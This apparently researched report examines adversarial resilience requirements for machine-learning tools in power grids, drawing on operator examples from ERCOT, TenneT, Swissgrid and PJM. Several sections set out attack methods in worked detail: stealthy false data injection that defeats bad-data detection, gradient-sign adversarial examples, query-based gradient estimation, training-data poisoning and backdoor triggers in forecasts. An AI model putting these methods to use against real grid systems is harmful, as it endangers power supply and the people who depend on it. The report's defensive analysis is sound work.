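# Adversarial resilience as a design requirement for AI tools in power systems

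## What do AI tools do on the grid, and what would a resilience requirement ask of them?

In power systems, adversarial resilience is the ability of a software tool and the grid around it to limit the harm from a deliberate attack and recover from it, including when the tool's own model has failed. The subject has developed alongside machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data instead of having a programmer write them. Grid operators use such software to forecast supply and demand, and researchers are testing it for advice and control. An attacker can make a tool err by falsifying the data it reads or tampering with the data it learned from. Treating resilience as a design requirement means deciding what the tool must do under attack before anyone builds or buys it, and keeping it out of service if it doesn't meet that requirement.

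### The grid and its limits

A transmission grid carries electricity over long distances at 100,000 to 765,000 volts. Engineers draw it as a network in which the nodes are buses, the points where lines, generators and consumers meet, and the links are lines and transformers. Buses sit inside substations, which usually have several busbars, the conductors to which everything else connects. An operator can therefore split one node into two by moving some of the lines to another busbar.

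Changing connections in this way, or switching whole lines in and out, relieves overloaded lines. Engineers call this topology control, and it costs almost nothing. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) points out that the more common remedy, paying power stations to change their output, is expensive.

Operators have to respect three kinds of limit. Each line has a thermal limit, because too much current heats the metal until the line sags towards the ground or equipment fails. The voltage at each bus must stay within a safe band. Generation must match consumption from moment to moment, which in Europe holds the frequency at 50 hertz. Current spreads over the lines according to physical laws, so nobody can send power from a chosen plant to a chosen customer. When one line drops out, its flow moves onto the others, which may then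 overload. A series of such failures, called a cascade, can end in a blackout.

Operators plan ahead using the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any one element. Swissgrid's *Annual Report 2023* calls the rule essential to secure operation. Suppose two parallel lines can each carry 100 megawatts and each carries 60. Neither line exceeds its limit, but the grid fails the test because losing one line would put 120 megawatts on the other.

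The rule covers single failures, but in 2022 a derecho (a long, fast-moving windstorm) left PJM Interconnection, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia, with 16 transmission outages and ten contingencies to manage together. PJM's tools and procedures were suited to one contingency and one constraint at a time, according to Walter, Cabezas and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*. An attacker could choose a combination like the one the storm produced by chance.

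### What the control room sees

Operators monitor all this through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which gathers flows, voltages and switch positions from substations every few seconds and carries commands back. Newer sensors called phasor measurement units report at least several times a second. SCADA is part of operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment, as distinct from office computing.

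The raw readings are noisy and incomplete, so the control room runs a state estimation, a calculation of the grid's voltages and flows from many imperfect measurements. In the standard form, z stands for the list of measurements and x for the unknown voltages at all the buses, and the two are related by

z = h(x) + e

where h is the physics of the network and e is measurement error. The software looks for the x that makes the squared differences between z and h(x), weighted by how accurate each meter is, as small as possible. Bad-data detection then examines the differences that remain and flags measurements which do not fit the estimated state. The test checks whether readings agree with one another and with the network model, which is a weaker thing than checking whether they are true. False data injection, the falsification of measurements on their way to this software, exploits the gap.

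Wrong inputs can also reach grid software without an attacker. ERCOT, which manages about 90% of the electric load in Texas, traced most pricing anomalies in its real-time market to erroneous data entering the dispatch software. Some of these problems could go undetected by its rule-based checks for more than six months, according to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). An operator therefore might not notice falsified data soon either.

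### Tools that forecast, tools that advise and tools that act

The damage a misled tool can do depends a good deal on what happens to its output. It may go into a forecast that people and other software consult, reach an operator as a recommendation, or go straight to the grid as a command.

Forecasting is the oldest of these uses. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications in Modern Power Systems* recounts that neural networks were predicting short-term demand early in the history of machine learning on the grid. Operators still seem most comfortable using AI for forecasting. ERCOT has two learned tools in service. One forecasts how much charge the batteries on its system hold, and the other forecasts the consumption of large flexible loads, which are big customers that can vary their demand quickly. Both update hourly and look ahead two hours in five-minute steps, then a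 day and a week in hourly steps. The main forecast averages seven models, with a separate neural network for some extreme weather. Staff see the results on an internal web platform they use to analyse market problems, so a bad forecast does harm only if it misleads a person.

Wilden (2026) reported in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that utilities use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first, and that uneven or unauditable outputs hold back wider use. One expert told her that few utilities could trace afterwards what data an AI system took in and why it produced its output. A utility that couldn't do so would have trouble determining after an incident whether there had been an attack.

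The best-documented advisory tool is GridOptions, which the Dutch transmission operator TenneT uses in its control room. It proposes ways of reconnecting nine substations in a congested part of the 110-kilovolt grid. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, explains that on the evening before each day, the software calculates the flows for every permitted arrangement of the substations, both with all elements in service and with single elements lost. It drops most arrangements that would breach a limit or last only briefly, then searches the rest for good sequences across the day, balancing lower flows against fewer switching operations. This leaves about 20 to 30 candidate schedules. TenneT's ordinary simulator recalculates them with a fuller model of the physics, and the operator chooses among them.

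The makers of GridOptions call it AI, but the process they describe uses flow calculation and optimisation, with no trained model. The recalculation appears to start from the same grid data and power forecasts as the search. If so, it would expose a crude approximation but miss a falsified forecast.

The operator is then the remaining check, but it is unknown how effective that check is. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) studied all eight senior operators who use GridOptions. All eight completed the 11 test tasks, a few with some help, and their trust in AI was a moderate 69 out of 100. The trial included no case in which the tool gave poor advice, so it shows that operators can use the tool but not whether they would notice its mistakes.

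Other advisory projects are at an earlier stage. California ISO's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* describes a pilot in which a language model helps process requests for planned maintenance. PJM tested a method that uses machine learning to choose which local circuits to disconnect in an emergency. The tests succeeded, but PJM concluded in internal discussions that an operator would still have to verify any plan before it was issued.

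Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission operator, has gone further by letting its Optimizer activate control energy without waiting for a person. Control energy is the reserve power that covers the difference between generation and consumption. Primary reserves respond automatically within seconds, and secondary reserves take over after some minutes (Swissgrid, 2025), with tertiary reserves for longer imbalances. The Optimizer forecasts the coming imbalance and activates the cheapest suitable offers. According to Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot* page, the company uses the manually activated reserve first and saves the automatic one for critical situations. Operators keep an overview and check the results regularly.

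The Optimizer began as a decision-support tool that operators hardly used, partly because using it took so much time, and Swissgrid brought in interns to raise the usage rate. According to Swissgrid (2026), the joint team then decided to try full automation and had it in productive operation between January and May 2025. A tool that starts out advising operators can thus end up acting on its own, in this case within a few months, and it then loses whatever protection the operator's judgement gave it.

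Some grid equipment already acts without a human decision. Protective relays disconnect overloaded lines and primary reserves respond automatically, following fixed rules that an engineer can read. It is still rare for a learned model to act in this way. Swissgrid calls the Optimizer artificial intelligence and a pilot application, but, as GridOptions shows, "artificial intelligence" can refer to optimisation as well as learning. The Optimizer is therefore better evidence for automated action than for control by a learned model. It also deals with buying balancing energy, not switching lines.

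NESO, Britain's system operator, counted 13 transmission operators across Europe, Asia and the United States with partially developed topology control tools in operation. But it judged current products "confined to test environments or limited control room support", with a handful of operators in the early stages of adding machine learning. ERCOT still lists real-time advice to operators as a potential use of AI. PJM, a regional transmission organisation (RTO), held its first annual innovation summit only in October 2026, under the theme "Applying AI to the RTO" (Khan, 2026, *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*).

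### How a learned controller chooses an action

Much of the research on learned control concerns reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and reward which action to take in each situation. The state is the information the agent receives about the grid at a given moment, such as the loading of every line and the position of every switch. The action is what the agent does next, such as reconnecting a line or splitting a bus. The reward is a number that scores the result, which might be higher when lines have more spare capacity. The policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of choosing action a in state s.

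Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return,

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over what might happen, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. One common way to learn V is to correct the old estimate after each step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

Here s′ is the next state, and α sets the size of the correction. If the step turned out better than the old estimate implied, V(s) rises. A grid with many thousands of possible states would need too large a table of values, so a neural network stands in for the table, the policy or both.

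The trials take place in simulation because operators would not let an untrained agent practise on a live grid. Most of this work uses Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French transmission operator RTE that advances in five-minute steps. AI4REALNET, a European project whose partners include RTE and TenneT, is using the same simulator to develop reinforcement-learning assistants for control rooms. Bessa (2026), in *AINETUS*, reported a plan to integrate the project's components on a virtual machine at RTE in April 2026, and kept to the principle that "Humans remain accountable". One component is meant to predict when an agent is about to fail.

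The conventional comparison is model predictive control, which optimises over an explicit model of the grid. At each step, the controller takes the measured state x₀ and looks for a sequence of actions u₀, u₁, … that minimises total cost over the next N steps. The sequence must satisfy a model of how the grid evolves, x₍ₖ₊₁₎ = f(xₖ, uₖ), and stay within thermal, voltage and other limits. The controller carries out only the first action, then measures the state and solves the problem again.

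Learned policies are attractive because they are fast. A trained neural network has done most of its computing beforehand, so it produces an answer almost at once. Exact optimisation over all the possible ways of connecting substations is NP-hard, so the computing time can increase extremely quickly as the grid grows. Van der Sar and colleagues add that many existing methods handle only a few substations or consider the grid at only a single moment.

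In model predictive control, a line's thermal limit is a constraint that the planned action must satisfy, provided the model and the measurements are right. A reinforcement-learning agent normally has no such constraint. It has only learned that overloads lower its reward, and nothing in its policy rules them out. A neural network may also respond sharply to a tiny change in its input, which makes it vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs altered, usually slightly, so that a model gives a wrong or harmful output. Both kinds of controller depend on their data, so if the measured state is false, even model predictive control will optimize its plan for the wrong grid conditions.

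### Reliability, robustness and resilience

Engineers use the terms reliability, adversarial robustness and resilience loosely, but the differences matter when someone writes a requirement. Reliability is the grid's ability to keep delivering power within its limits, both in ordinary operation and through the failures that planners expect, and the usual test is N-1. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a model keeps performing when someone deliberately alters its inputs or surroundings. Resilience covers both the tool and the grid around it, and it still applies after the model has failed.

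If an attacker falsified the readings from some of the batteries in a forecast like ERCOT's, a robust model would still give roughly the right total. A model that is not robust might be off by half. The system would still be resilient if the software detected the implausible jump and switched to a simpler method, and if operators held enough reserve to cover the difference in the meantime. Conversely, a model can withstand every attack in a test suite, but operators may still have no way to cope when a new one succeeds if nobody has planned for running without the model.

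Recovery depends on someone noticing that a model's performance has declined. Walter and colleagues describe how models become less accurate when conditions no longer resemble their training data, as when pandemic restrictions cut PJM's weekday peak demand by an average of 10.4% between March and May 2020. Because the decline can be gradual, they found it hard to say when staff should retrain a model or switch to a backup. An attacker who shifted the data a little each week would presumably cause a decline that looked much the same.

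### Which risks a resilience requirement covers

The usual map of what can go wrong comes from the US government. U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Delivers Initial Risk Assessment on Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure* (2024) announced an interim assessment that the department had prepared with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. It identified ten broad groups of applications and four categories of risk:

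- unintentional failure of AI
- adversarial attacks against AI
- hostile applications of AI, such as an intruder using it to plan or speed up an attack
- compromise of the AI software supply chain

Adversarial resilience concerns attacks against AI. It covers the supply chain only where a supplier's data or pre-trained model has been tampered with before it arrives. PJM's staff name data poisoning, the corruption of training data, among the risks they see. Ordinary software flaws in a supplier's product and attackers' use of AI against equipment that has no AI in it are wider problems outside its scope.

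Attacks and accidents are harder to separate in practice than on the list. A broken sensor and a falsified one can send the same number, so a fallback that copes with the first may also cope with the second. But an attacker, unlike a random fault, can look for the error that does the most harm and try again after the defence changes. Passing every test for random faults therefore does not show that a tool can withstand an attack.

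### What makes resilience a design requirement

A design requirement is a testable statement, fixed before a tool is built or bought, of what the tool must do and under which conditions. For GridOptions, TenneT's developers specified that the calculation may take about an hour, that it must use operational grid models and forecasts, that the analysis must include busbar outages, and that the simulator already in operational use must produce the flows shown to operators. These requirements are all testable, but none concerns an attacker. That was perhaps reasonable for a first version with an operator making every decision, but meeting them all does not show how the tool behaves on falsified data.

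Setting the requirement early matters because many later choices depend on it, including which data feeds the tool reads, whether an independent measurement exists to compare them with, and what operators will do without the tool. ERCOT has already encountered a mild form of this problem. Data that nobody used to consider sensitive may need better security and backup once a learned tool uses it for critical decisions, and ERCOT warns that this can add cost and complexity.

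A resilience requirement has to be testable, so "the tool shall be secure against manipulation" is too vague. The requirement needs a threat model describing what the attacker knows, wants, can reach and can change, and a measurable limit on the resulting harm. Failing the test has to block deployment, which means a project manager can't waive the test on launch day because the tool is otherwise ready.

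The statement's contents should depend on the tool's authority. For a forecast, it might cap the error that a given amount of falsified data can cause and require a simpler forecast as a fallback. An advisory tool needs more because its safety depends on the operator. Testing it would mean giving operators bad recommendations in a trial and counting how many they catch, which the TenneT study did not do. When a tool acts on its own, no one checks its output before it affects the grid, so the statement would have to set hard limits on its actions, enforced by a separate system, and require a tested way of handing control back. Swissgrid's experience suggests that an advisory tool should also have to pass the stricter test for tools that act before anyone lets it act.

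## How can an attacker mislead such a tool, and how much harm follows?

The harm an attacker can do depends on what they know and can access, so any estimate of damage must start with a threat model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) publishes a vocabulary for attacks on machine learning that fits grid tools well. It classifies attackers by their goals, what they control and how much they know about the model.

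### Aims, knowledge and access

NIST sorts attacks into those that make a system unavailable, those that make it give wrong outputs and those that extract private information. Wrong outputs are the main worry on a grid. Some attackers would settle for any error, since a run of bad recommendations wastes money and erodes operators' trust in the tool. Others want a particular error, such as a command that overloads a chosen line. The harm depends on what the tool does. According to a task force of the IEEE Power and Energy Society, a misled forecasting tool can lead to bad generation schedules and reserve plans, while a misled controller can take unsafe or destabilising actions (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems*).

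An attacker with full knowledge has the model's structure, settings and training data. Such attackers may be rare, but engineers test against them because they are the worst case. A query-only attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. An attacker with no access to the model can train a substitute on similar data and attack that, hoping the real model makes the same mistakes.

To falsify a tool's inputs, an attacker needs access to sensors, to the communications that carry their readings, or to an outside service such as a weather feed. Poisoning requires access to the training data, perhaps months before the tool enters service. An attacker who can edit the model files needs neither kind of access. An attacker can also change the grid itself, for instance by disconnecting a line, without tampering with the data.

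These routes look very different from the control room. An input attack falsifies the readings without changing the grid. Poisoning falsifies some of the records used to train the model, though today's readings may all be true. After a physical attack, the grid has changed and the readings are true. Bad-data detection can help only against false readings, and it misses some of them.

### False readings that agree with one another

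*False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) exposes the gap in bad-data detection using the direct-current approximation, a simplified model in which the gap is easiest to see. The model treats the flow on a line as proportional to the difference in voltage angle between its ends. The voltage angle measures how far the alternating voltage at one bus runs ahead of that at another. The general relation z = h(x) + e then becomes z = Hx + e, where H is a fixed table of numbers that depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties.

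Take three buses joined in a triangle, with a meter on each line. Bus 1 serves as the reference, so the unknowns are the angles at buses 2 and 3. If the lines are identical and the units are convenient,

H = [[−1, 0], [0, −1], [1, −1]]

where the rows give the flows from bus 1 to bus 2, from bus 1 to bus 3 and from bus 2 to bus 3. Suppose the true flows are 0.9, 1.0 and 0.1. They obey the one rule that physics imposes on this triangle. The drop in angle from bus 1 to bus 3 is the same by either route, so the flows on lines 1–2 and 2–3 must add up to the flow on line 1–3.

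An attacker now raises the reading on line 2–3 by 0.3, to 0.4, so no pair of angles fits all three readings. With equally accurate meters, the least-squares calculation spreads the discrepancy across the three lines and gives estimated flows of 0.8, 1.1 and 0.3. The differences between readings and estimates, called residuals, are 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1. Their combined size, the square root of the sum of their squares, is about 0.17, and the software raises an alarm if that exceeds a threshold τ. Even if it raises the alarm, it can't identify the bad meter, because an error of 0.3 on any of the three lines would leave residuals of the same size.

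The attacker can avoid triggering the alarm by falsifying a second meter. If the reading on line 1–2 is lowered by 0.3, to 0.6, the three readings become 0.6, 1.0 and 0.4, which obey the rule exactly, so the residual is zero. The changes of −0.3, 0 and 0.3 are what the meters would have shown if the angle at bus 2 had risen by 0.3. In symbols, the attacker has added a = Hc with c = (0.3, 0). If line 1–2 has a limit of 0.8, it is overloaded at its true flow of 0.9, but the control room sees a flow of 0.6, which is within the limit.

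Liu and colleagues proved that this works for any c. Adding Hc to the readings shifts the estimated state from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the residual that the honest readings would have left. A stricter threshold therefore doesn't help. It would produce more false alarms on honest data and catch no more attacks of this form.

More measurements help, up to a point. Liu and colleagues showed that, with m measurements and n unknowns, an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always construct a hidden attack. In the triangle m − n is 1, so any two meters are enough. If the plant at bus 1 had its own meter, that meter would read 1.9 when the false flows implied 1.6, and the attacker would have to falsify it as well. On a large grid, far fewer meters than the general bound can be enough, because each angle affects only nearby readings.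 In simulations on a 300-bus test grid with 1,122 meters, the attacker could usually introduce a chosen error in one chosen angle by controlling 10 of them.

The attacker in the 2011 paper needs to know H, which changes whenever maintenance or a fault takes equipment out of service. Utilities normally keep that information inside the control centre. The approximation also ignores the nonlinear behaviour of actual power flows, and Liu and colleagues acknowledged that this could limit the attack on large grids.

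Later papers address both restrictions. *Learning Without Adversarial Training* (2026) describes false data that satisfy the full alternating-current equations, keep the residual at every bus below its threshold and leave the exchange with neighbouring areas unchanged. That attacker still knows the network model, at least approximately. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) describes an attack that needs neither the network model nor access to the detectors. It uses neural networks to learn, from past readings of some of the sensors, roughly how power and voltage vary together. In tests against ten detectors and a full nonlinear state estimation, it balanced staying hidden with distorting the estimate better than the attacks it was compared with. Keeping the network model secret is therefore a weaker protection than it seemed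 in 2011.

A learned tool that takes its data from the state estimator receives this false picture after it has passed the control room's own check. In the triangle, even a flawless topology controller might send more power down line 1–2, because the data show spare capacity there. Making the model less sensitive to unusual inputs wouldn't prevent this mistake, since the false state can be an ordinary one that appeared many times in training. Protection against this attack has to come from outside the model, such as from a meter the attacker can't reach.

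### Small changes that exploit the model

Learning adds a separate weakness, because adversarial examples let an attacker get a bad decision without misrepresenting the grid very much. Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, write the attacker's problem as

maximise d(π(s + δ), π(s)) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here s is the true set of readings, δ is the false part the attacker adds, and π gives the controller's action. The function d measures how far the attack shifts that action from the one the controller would otherwise have taken. The bound ε keeps δ small enough that the altered readings still look normal.

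Nobody can solve this exactly for a large neural network, but an approximation works well. The attacker calculates the gradient g, which records how steeply the objective rises as each input rises. Then every input moves a small step η in whichever direction makes things worse:

s ← clip(s + η · sign(g))

The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, and the clip operation pulls back any input that has moved more than ε from its true value. Researchers call a single large step the fast gradient sign method, and a series of small steps projected gradient descent.

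Small changes to a model's inputs have a much larger effect when they all push the output in the same direction. Suppose a model has 1,000 inputs, and changing any one of them by one unit moves the output by 0.01. Changing one input by 0.05 moves the output by 0.0005, which nobody would notice. Changing all of them by 0.05, each in the harmful direction, moves the output by 0.5. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the output by about 0.016, so a model that copes well with noisy meters can still fail badly under attack.

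A query-only attacker can't calculate the gradient directly but can estimate it by nudging each input up and down by a small amount h and comparing the results:

gᵢ ≈ [L(s + heᵢ) − L(s − heᵢ)] / 2h

L is the attacker's objective, and eᵢ means that only input i changes. The estimate can be rough, because the attack uses only its sign. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, finding the false data for each time step took under half a second.

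### The damage to learned controllers

Those experiments date from 2021 and their controllers are simple by current standards, but they are still useful because they compare learned controllers with a conventional one. The controllers set the output of generators and batteries on a simulated 39-bus grid. The score was a penalty for lost energy, overloaded lines and bad voltages, so values nearer zero are better. Two controllers used reinforcement learning (PPO and A2C), and the third used model predictive control with a simplified model of the grid. The attacker could alter the normalised inputs by up to 5%, and each average covers 200 test samples.

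| Controller | No attack | Random noise | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predictive control | −1.41 ± 0.7 | −1.55 ± 0.8 | −2.44 ± 0.9 |
| PPO | −2.91 ± 1.1 | −1.72 ± 1.8 | −15.44 ± 12.5 |
| A2C | −1.42 ± 1.0 | −2.22 ± 2.1 | −8.21 ± 6.1 |

All three controllers did worse under the targeted attack, but the two learned controllers lost far more than the conventional one. Their results also varied widely, with standard deviations of 12.5 and 6.1. The attack did modest harm in some samples and severe harm in others, and the severe cases matter more for a grid than the average.

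The exact figures may be unreliable. The PPO controller scored better with random noise than with clean data, which is hard to explain. The scoring also imposed a large penalty whenever the power-flow calculation had no solution, so a few such failures could change an average substantially. The broad result, that learned controllers lost more performance than the conventional one, also held on a 6-bus grid. The PPO controller's score fell from −0.13 to −5.91 on that grid, while the score of model predictive control fell only from −0.67 to −0.73.

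One of the 6-bus tests shows how an attack could affect equipment, which a score doesn't measure. The attacker tried to push a particular line towards its limit, using false readings that led the PPO controller to charge a battery during peak demand. The line was overloaded for more than eight hours of the 24-hour test.

Chen and colleagues also attacked a topology controller. The attack cut its average reward from 202 to 42 and the time before the simulated grid failed from about 18 steps to 5. These results are weaker evidence because, at the usual five minutes a step, the controller kept the grid running for only an hour and a half on average even without an attack. They also report a standard deviation of 495 steps around a mean of 14, which is larger than 200 survival times with that mean could produce.

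The 5% bound limits how much each reading changes but doesn't require the altered readings to be physically consistent with one another. Chen and colleagues assumed, but did not test, that small changes would pass bad-data detection. Zografopoulos and colleagues describe a comparison that casts doubt on that assumption. Gradient-sign changes quickly misled an image classifier while the picture still looked normal. Against a learned detector of false grid data, the same method steadily raised the residual and set off the conventional alarm before the attack began to succeed often. A control room with a working residual test might therefore have caught some of the 2021 attacks. The test would not cover inputs that bypass state estimation, such as a battery's reported charge or a forecast from an outside supplier.

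Researchers still use much the same formulation. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) uses both gradient-sign methods to add bounded false changes to a voltage controller's inputs, but lets the attacker alter only voltage readings. This threat model is more specific than one in which the attacker can alter every input at once.

### From a bad forecast to a bad decision

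*Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) examines how falsified forecasts affect the decisions based on them, using a simulated 123-bus distribution feeder recovering from a blackout. The feeder splits into four microgrids, small networks that can run alone, and each reconnects its customers in stages. A neural network forecasts the customers' demand from 72 hours of past consumption and weather, and the restoration plan relies on that forecast.

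The attacker altered only the weather data, which utilities often obtain from outside services. The attacker chose the few values with the steepest gradients instead of changing every value slightly. Altering ten of them increased the forecasting error, on average, about 2.4 times as much as a standard gradient attack did for one type of network and 3.4 times as much for another. The researchers then tested each restoration plan against the true demand.

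In one microgrid, altering four values made the plan fail at its second stage and left 81% of demand without power. Altering six values in another left 22% of demand unserved, and altering eight in a third left about 1% unserved. The fourth microgrid restored power to all its customers despite the attack, probably because its batteries had more room to absorb the difference.

In the worst failure, the forecast differed from the true load by only 22 kilowatts in about 2,844, or less than 1%, at the stage where the plan broke down. The units that balance the microgrid couldn't change their output fast enough to cover the difference. A forecast that nobody had tampered with could easily miss by as much, so the failure was due at least as much to a restoration plan with almost no slack as to the attack. Chao and colleagues assumed the forecast was otherwise accurate, so their result doesn't show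 how often the same plan would fail without an attack.

Attackers can also reach the grid through its customers. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) examines factories that schedule production for hours when electricity is forecast to be cheap. The attacks alter the forecast's input data and are designed to damage scheduling decisions as much as possible while staying hidden. They caused large shifts in the price forecasts, and the study traces these into the production schedules.

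The false data may even enter before the utility or its suppliers make any forecast. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) shows that corrupted weather observations can alter the extreme weather predictions of AI systems of the kind used in Google DeepMind's GenCast model, without much changing the statistics of the input. A utility that used such a forecast to plan its wind and solar output would inherit the error, even if its own network were secure.

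### Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

Poisoning moves the attack to an earlier point, when the model is still learning. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid*, express it as one optimisation inside another:

choose Dₚ to maximise L(Dₜ, θ*), where θ* minimises h(θ; D ∪ Dₚ)

D is the genuine training data and Dₚ is the set of records the attacker plants. Training on both produces the model settings θ*, which minimize the training error h. The attacker wants the Dₚ that makes the trained model perform worst on the cases Dₜ. Finding it is hard because each candidate Dₚ leads to a different model, so in principle the attacker has to repeat the training to test each one.

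General poisoning makes a model worse all the time, so ordinary testing may reveal it. A backdoor is harder to find. The attacker plants training records that pair a particular pattern, the trigger, with a false answer. The trained model performs normally until the trigger appears in its inputs, then gives the false answer. A utility could test such a model on years of clean data and see nothing wrong. NIST notes that a backdoor requires control over data both during training and afterwards, so the attacker needs a second intrusion.

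*Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor attack on forecasts of small-scale generation, such as rooftop solar, on a distribution network. Earlier methods trained the model to produce a simple false pattern and measured success by how closely the forecast matched it. This attack is designed around the decisions that depend on the forecast. It finds the hours in which an error would raise operating costs most, then models the false forecast on real past periods that were expensive to manage. In simulations of three operating tasks, it caused larger losses than the earlier methods, including BackTime, which distorted the forecast more.

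A requirement that limited only forecast error would rank the two attacks in the wrong order. The requirement would also have to limit the cost or the overloads that result when the network operates on the forecast.

It is less clear how easily anyone could carry out this attack. Chen and colleagues describe an attacker who sees only the inputs and outputs of the forecaster and of the software that uses it. But their method trains the forecasting model and the trigger together, which seems to suit a dishonest supplier better than an intruder who inserts records into a utility's archive.

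Backdoors can affect fault detection too. *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jean and Kuniyilh, 2026) reports a successful attack with 10% of the training data poisoned. In a year of hourly records, that would be 876 hours. That is a lot for an intruder to alter unnoticed, but not for a company that supplies the whole dataset. The planted records also have to look like real grid measurements. *Physics-Constrained Backdoor Attacks on Power System Fault Localization* (2022) requires them to stay within equipment limits and pass bad-data detection, so a utility that filters its archive only for impossible values would keep them.

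The damage from poisoning may also depend on how a tool turns its prediction into an action. *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality* (Agah, 2025) compared three designs for neural networks that approximate optimal power flow, the calculation of the cheapest way to run generators within the grid's limits. The first maps inputs directly to a decision, the second is trained with penalties for breaking limits, and the third repairs the network's answer afterwards. Repair can bring an unsafe answer back within limits, but the result may still cost more than necessary.

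### What makes these attacks difficult

Most of the attacks above assume that the attacker already has access to the data. In *On Credibility of Adversarial Examples against Learning-Based Grid Voltage Stability Assessment*, Song, Tan and colleagues tested how much access an attacker would need. They trained a neural network to predict whether a simulated 39-bus grid would recover from a fault, based on one second of voltage readings after the fault. On clean data it was right 99.5% of the time. They then tried six standard attacks, allowing changes of up to 20% of normal voltage and varying the number of buses whose readings the attacker could alter.

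Random noise of that size on every bus barely affected accuracy, which stayed at 99.3%. Planned changes were much more effective, but only when they covered enough buses. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the strongest attack reduced accuracy to 84.2% with control of 15 buses and to 45.5% with control of 20. Song and colleagues concluded that an attacker needs to compromise the voltage traces of about half the buses, a rule of thumb they had also reported in a 2021 conference version, *Understanding Credibility of Adversarial Examples against Smart Grid*.

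To alter half the buses of a real transmission system, an attacker would have to compromise a formidable number of substations or communication links. But the rule isn't a safe minimum, because the experiment always altered the buses in numerical order and doesn't show how few an attacker would need if they picked the most influential ones. The forecasting attack by Chao and colleagues, in which a handful of well-chosen values caused most of the damage, suggests that the choice could matter a lot. However, a 20% change in voltage is large, and an attacker limited to smaller changes would presumably need more buses. *QSTAformer* (2025) tests a newer stability model with changes of 1% to 5%, which are closer to what a faulty meter might produce.

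Timing is another obstacle. Several of the attacks calculate a different change for each set of readings, so the attacker has to intercept the whole one-second trace, work out the false version and send it on before the assessment begins. Universal attacks need no live readings because they use a change prepared in advance that works on most inputs. Under one of them, accuracy fell from 99.2% to 62.8% as the number of buses rose from 15 to 20. Song and colleagues consider universal attacks as credible as the 2011 false data injection attack, which also works without knowledge of the grid's current flows.

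Keeping the model secret provided little protection. Song and colleagues trained a substitute network on the same data and designed attacks against the substitute. The fast gradient sign method, which tailors the attack to each input, still reduced the real model's accuracy to 56.7% with 20 buses, and the universal attacks were almost as effective as when they were designed against the real model. Two of the more elaborate methods stopped working, apparently because they fitted the substitute too closely. Relying on the secrecy of the network's settings is therefore too optimistic, especially if a former employee or supplier could have kept the training data.

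An attacker already inside the control centre would have little reason to calculate an attack on the model's inputs because, as Song and colleagues point out, they could simply change the assessment from "unstable" to "stable". Such attacks make most sense for someone who can reach the field equipment, the communications or an outside data supplier but not the control centre. A threat model for a learned tool should be most specific about those three points of access.

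These obstacles do not limit an attacker who changes the grid instead of the data. Opening a breaker takes a line out of service but leaves every reading accurate. An attacker can also disrupt the grid physically without touching the utility's equipment. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that Europe's grid could lose synchronism, the common rhythm in which all its generators turn, if malware controlled the power consumption of more than 2.5 million devices. The danger for a learned controller is that such an attack moves the grid into a condition unlike any in the controller's training. Researchers usually simulate the simplest case, in which an opponent disconnects lines.

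## Does training a tool against attacks reduce their impact?

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs or situations so that it learns to cope with them. For example, an agent can be trained against an opponent that disconnects power lines. *Trustworthiness of Deep Learning Under Adversarial Attacks in Power Systems* (2025) cites a proposal to treat adversarial resilience as a critical design requirement because this can reduce the impact of attacks. Adversarial training is the most direct way to try this. In simulation, it has greatly reduced the damage from some of the attacks used in training. There is much less evidence that it helps against an attacker who studies the trained tool and looks for a new attack.

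### A contest between two policies

In reinforcement learning, adversarial training adds a second policy, the attacker's, which gains whatever the agent loses. If θ stands for the agent's settings, θ′ for the attacker's, and J(θ, θ′) for the agent's expected total reward when the two meet, the problem is

max over θ of [ min over θ′ of J(θ, θ′) ]

The inner part finds the attacker that does the most harm to a given agent. The outer part then chooses the agent whose worst case is least bad. When the attacker falsifies readings instead of cutting lines, the inner part is the kind of gradient attack described in the previous section.

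Suppose a tool can follow one of three policies and an attacker can cut one of two lines. The numbers are how many steps each policy survives, and they are invented for illustration.

| Policy | Line 1 cut | Line 2 cut |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 400 |
| B | 300 | 250 |
| C | 600 | 20 |

The worst cases are 50, 250 and 20, so the max-min choice is B. But if the attacker in training always cuts line 1, training will favour C, which does twice as well as B under that attack but worse than B when line 2 is cut.

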